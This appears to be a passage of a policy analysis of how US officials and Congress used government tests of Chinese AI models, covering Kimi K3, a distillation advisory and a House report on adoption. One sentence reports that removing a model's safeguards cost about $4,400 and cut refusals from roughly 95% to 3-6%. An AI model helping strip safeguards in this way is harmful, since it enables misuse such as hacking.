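Lutnick said the United States still led, much as he had said about DeepSeek in September 2025. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the "Kimi Panic" should stop and linked this to an argument for light regulation.

The two parts of Sacks's message don't obviously fit together. Opponents of regulating American developers often argue that China is so close behind that any delay would give it the lead. If China is well behind, America has more time for safety rules, so calm about Kimi K3 weakens that argument. Sacks may have been worried instead that frightened officials would rush into restrictions. Around that time, 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

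President Trump doesn't seem to have cited the test. CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026), published the day after the test, described pressure on Trump to respond because many companies preferred Chinese models to "more powerful, but pricier" American ones. The test could do little to change that preference, because companies that choose a weaker model for its lower price already know it is weaker.

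To explain Kimi K3, the White House said that Moonshot had trained it using banned American chips in Thailand and data taken illicitly from American laboratories. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called such copying "IP theft". Both took it for granted that the model was good and objected to how Moonshot had achieved this. By the end of July, the administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models, so the test evidently hadn't settled the matter.

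The clearest use of the test against Moonshot's claim to match the best American models came from outside the government. In an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations on July 31, its senior fellow Chris McGuire said the joint assessment put Kimi K3 "closer to six months behind" in hacking. The testers had given no figure in months, so McGuire may have estimated this from their chart. CAISI's comparisons imply a slightly shorter gap of three to five months.

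By the end of the same answer, McGuire said China was 6 to 8 months behind the United States, without mentioning hacking. The test had measured only hacking, so it couldn't support this broader figure. Other evidence might, but Epoch AI's index had put Kimi K3 closer to five months behind. Despite the American lead, McGuire wanted the government to cut China off from American computing power, arguing that China was keeping up only by using American technology.

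Nobody seems to have publicly changed their mind because of the test. Share prices may have reacted to it, but the arguments over the sell-off were about chips and profits. On July 31, eight days after the test, two House committees announced they were continuing an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

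### The advisory on copied models

On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of building their models largely by distilling American ones. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say distillation was the core of the companies' strategy, and that they extracted billions of tokens through fraudulent accounts and a gray market of resellers, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

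DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million had made the company famous and unsettled Wall Street. Twenty months later, the agencies also called the figure misleading because it left out the true cost of the distilled data. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, considered this the sharpest line in the document.

The agencies' dates for the distillation can't be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but their list of those models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out even later. DeepSeek updated V3 several times that year, so the agencies may have merged evidence about different versions.

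They also say that Moonshot used "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. That is enough time to collect many of Fable 5's answers and use them in the last stage of training, but most of Kimi K3's ability presumably came from earlier work.

The advisory contains no new test of the Chinese models. The agencies wrote in their summary that distillation makes development significantly faster, but they didn't say by how many months, so readers can't work out from the advisory how far behind Chinese developers would be without distillation.

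The agencies' recommendation that American companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers could interfere with future comparisons. Like distillers, independent testers send thousands of unusual questions from a few accounts, so a company might mistake them for distillers and alter its responses. The American model would then score worse than it should, and Chinese models would look closer to it than they are. CAISI is less likely to be mistaken for a distiller because it has agreements with the main American developers.

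### The House report of November 20

The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China had announced their joint investigation on April 29, two days before CAISI published its eight-month figure. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) cites the growing adoption of Chinese models and suspected distillation as the reasons. The select committee already had an estimate of the lag, because Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute had cited Epoch AI's average of seven months in testimony two weeks earlier.

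Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Homeland Security chairman, published their findings in November as a 50-page report with a classified annex. In its headline, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models.

Most of the evidence is about adoption. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarizes what the committees learned from three companies:

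- Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One assistant handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding software, on a Moonshot model. The public learned of this only when an independent developer noticed.
- DoorDash had put 25 families of Chinese models to more than trivial use. It estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one that was built into a larger system, but could switch most others almost immediately.

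Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the preceding year. The best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the most recent independent ranking the committees consulted. Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and hadn't paid one, which partly explains why the government finds it hard to track companies' use of Chinese models.

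In their foreword, the chairmen also wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month Chinese lag "no longer holds in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity". They based this on Z.ai's newest open-weight model, GLM-5.3. An American developer had reported that the model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, and NIST had found it the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. The House Homeland Security Committee refers to Z.ai by its former name, Zhipu, and to CAISI by the name of its parent agency, NIST.

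NIST's finding that GLM-5.3 ranks above other open-weight models can't support the conclusion by itself, because it would be true whether the best American models were one month ahead or 20. The comparison with Mythos Preview came from Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. The chairmen kept the two sources apart, but Bot Mutiny attributed the finding that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits to "a NIST and frontier-developer assessment", which makes it sound as though the government had confirmed Anthropic's result.

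The lag also hadn't shrunk as much as the foreword suggests. The chairmen wrote that Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release "just five months earlier", which is only one month less than the assumed six. The gap between Anthropic's announcement in April and Z.ai's in August was four months. But CAISI had already estimated in July that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in hacking, so the chairmen could have used that government figure, rather than relying on Anthropic, to reject the six-month assumption.

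The potential danger of a model from a few months ago had changed more. A lag of six months is reassuring if the best models of six months ago couldn't do much harm. After Mythos Preview, the same lag meant anyone might soon be able to download a model that was very good at hacking. The model's safeguards wouldn't prevent misuse for long, since removing them reportedly cost about $4,400 and cut refusals from roughly 95% to between 3 and 6%.

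The chairmen's example of actual harm involved a different developer, DeepSeek. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the House Homeland Security Committee cites, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. In both 2025 and 2026, CAISI had found DeepSeek's models weak at hacking compared with the leading American models. If the public reports are right, a model that was far behind was still good enough to help breach major banks. That would support CNAS's argument in June that Chinese systems should be judged by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are.

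### What Congress wants next

The committees made 12 recommendations. They want the government to support American open-weight models and set a standard for tracing where a model comes from. The recommendations would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, apart from narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The committees also want systematic evaluation of Chinese models, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

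Neither Smalley nor Bot Mutiny names the agency that would do the evaluations. CAISI is the obvious candidate, since assessing "adversary" systems has been one of its tasks since June 2025. Money is more likely to be the obstacle. Ten million dollars a year might pay for evaluations of a few Chinese models, but DoorDash alone had approved 25 families of them.

Other members of Congress wanted more assessments. In August, senators drafted the *China AI Power Report Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would require a report on China's advanced AI capabilities within 180 days and then annually for three years. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (*Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, The Star, 2026).

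A law that only requires reporting on risks could make the published results less reliable. CAISI found GLM-5.2 harder to hijack than other Chinese models it had tested, which businesses need to know when choosing a model. An agency ordered to publicize dangers would have less reason to report such a finding.

### How the same tests calm and alarm

A test can lower alarm when a developer has made a bold claim that the testers can check. In May, CAISI directly compared its own estimate of V4 Pro's lag, eight months, with the two months implied by DeepSeek's scores. McGuire made the same kind of comparison with the Kimi K3 test, but used a figure the testers hadn't published. A test does less to lower alarm when the developer's claim is modest or concerns something the testers didn't measure.

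Reports can raise alarm by naming a new record holder, as the November foreword shows. CAISI gave a title of this kind to Kimi K2 Thinking, V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 in turn. Each model may have deserved it, but these titles are weak evidence of whether China is catching up. CAISI tends to test the strongest new models, and new models tend to be better than old ones, so it could announce a record every few months even if China were falling further behind.

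The eight-month lag was an average over several subjects and never applied to hacking alone, so it can also mislead readers who use it to predict when China will match a particular US model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and adding eight months gives December for a Chinese equivalent. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four months before that, in August, and by Anthropic's count of working exploits it matched Mythos Preview, though only at hacking. A reader who had expected December would think China had suddenly sped up.

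Something similar happened with Kimi K3. Gordon reports that many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, hadn't expected a Chinese model to approach the best American ones for another six months, and that Elon Musk had suggested the first quarter of 2027. Neither man is known to have relied on CAISI's figure. But a model that seems to arrive before the date people had in mind alarms them more than it would if nobody had made a forecast.

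Evidence that Chinese models lag may also just shift the worry from capability to adoption. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026), published in September, argued that the United States had bet on frontier models and could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. On that view, the United States could keep its eight-month lead and still lose most of the world's users. Even alarming test results may not change what companies buy. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that companies would "as always" ignore security for a lower initial cost.

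There seem to be no surveys or experiments on how these reports affected officials' beliefs. The evidence is public statements, which show how people used the results but not what they thought in private. Lutnick praised American leadership after the DeepSeek tests of 2025 and again after Kimi K3. Moolenaar was worried about Chinese AI before CAISI had tested any of it, and was still worried 18 months later. Both may have found support for what they already believed, but officials who had been right from the start could have made the same statements. A researcher could find out more fairly easily by asking congressional staff to estimate how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, giving half of them CAISI's ranking of GLM-5.3 and the other half the model's scores beside those of American models, and then asking them again.

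### A new name for CAISI

In late September 2026, Trump said he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence". IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reported that he also backed self-regulation by the industry and promised to preserve America's lead over China. An executive order that month made the change, according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), and other agencies followed. NIST's web page on artificial intelligence, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), was last edited on September 30. Some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026).

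CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In the new name, "innovation" comes before "standards".

The unit's tasks hardly changed, except that "SI" replaced "AI". Its page on the NIST website even has a "CAISI Research Blog" and links to the "CAISI Assessment" of GLM-5.2.

The new wording could cause confusion, because most people understand superintelligence to mean a machine far cleverer than any human. An official abroad who reads that the American government is assessing "adversary SI systems" might conclude that China already has one, when the phrase covers ordinary models such as DeepSeek's. After the renaming, there is still no requirement in any of the unit's six tasks to publish its findings.
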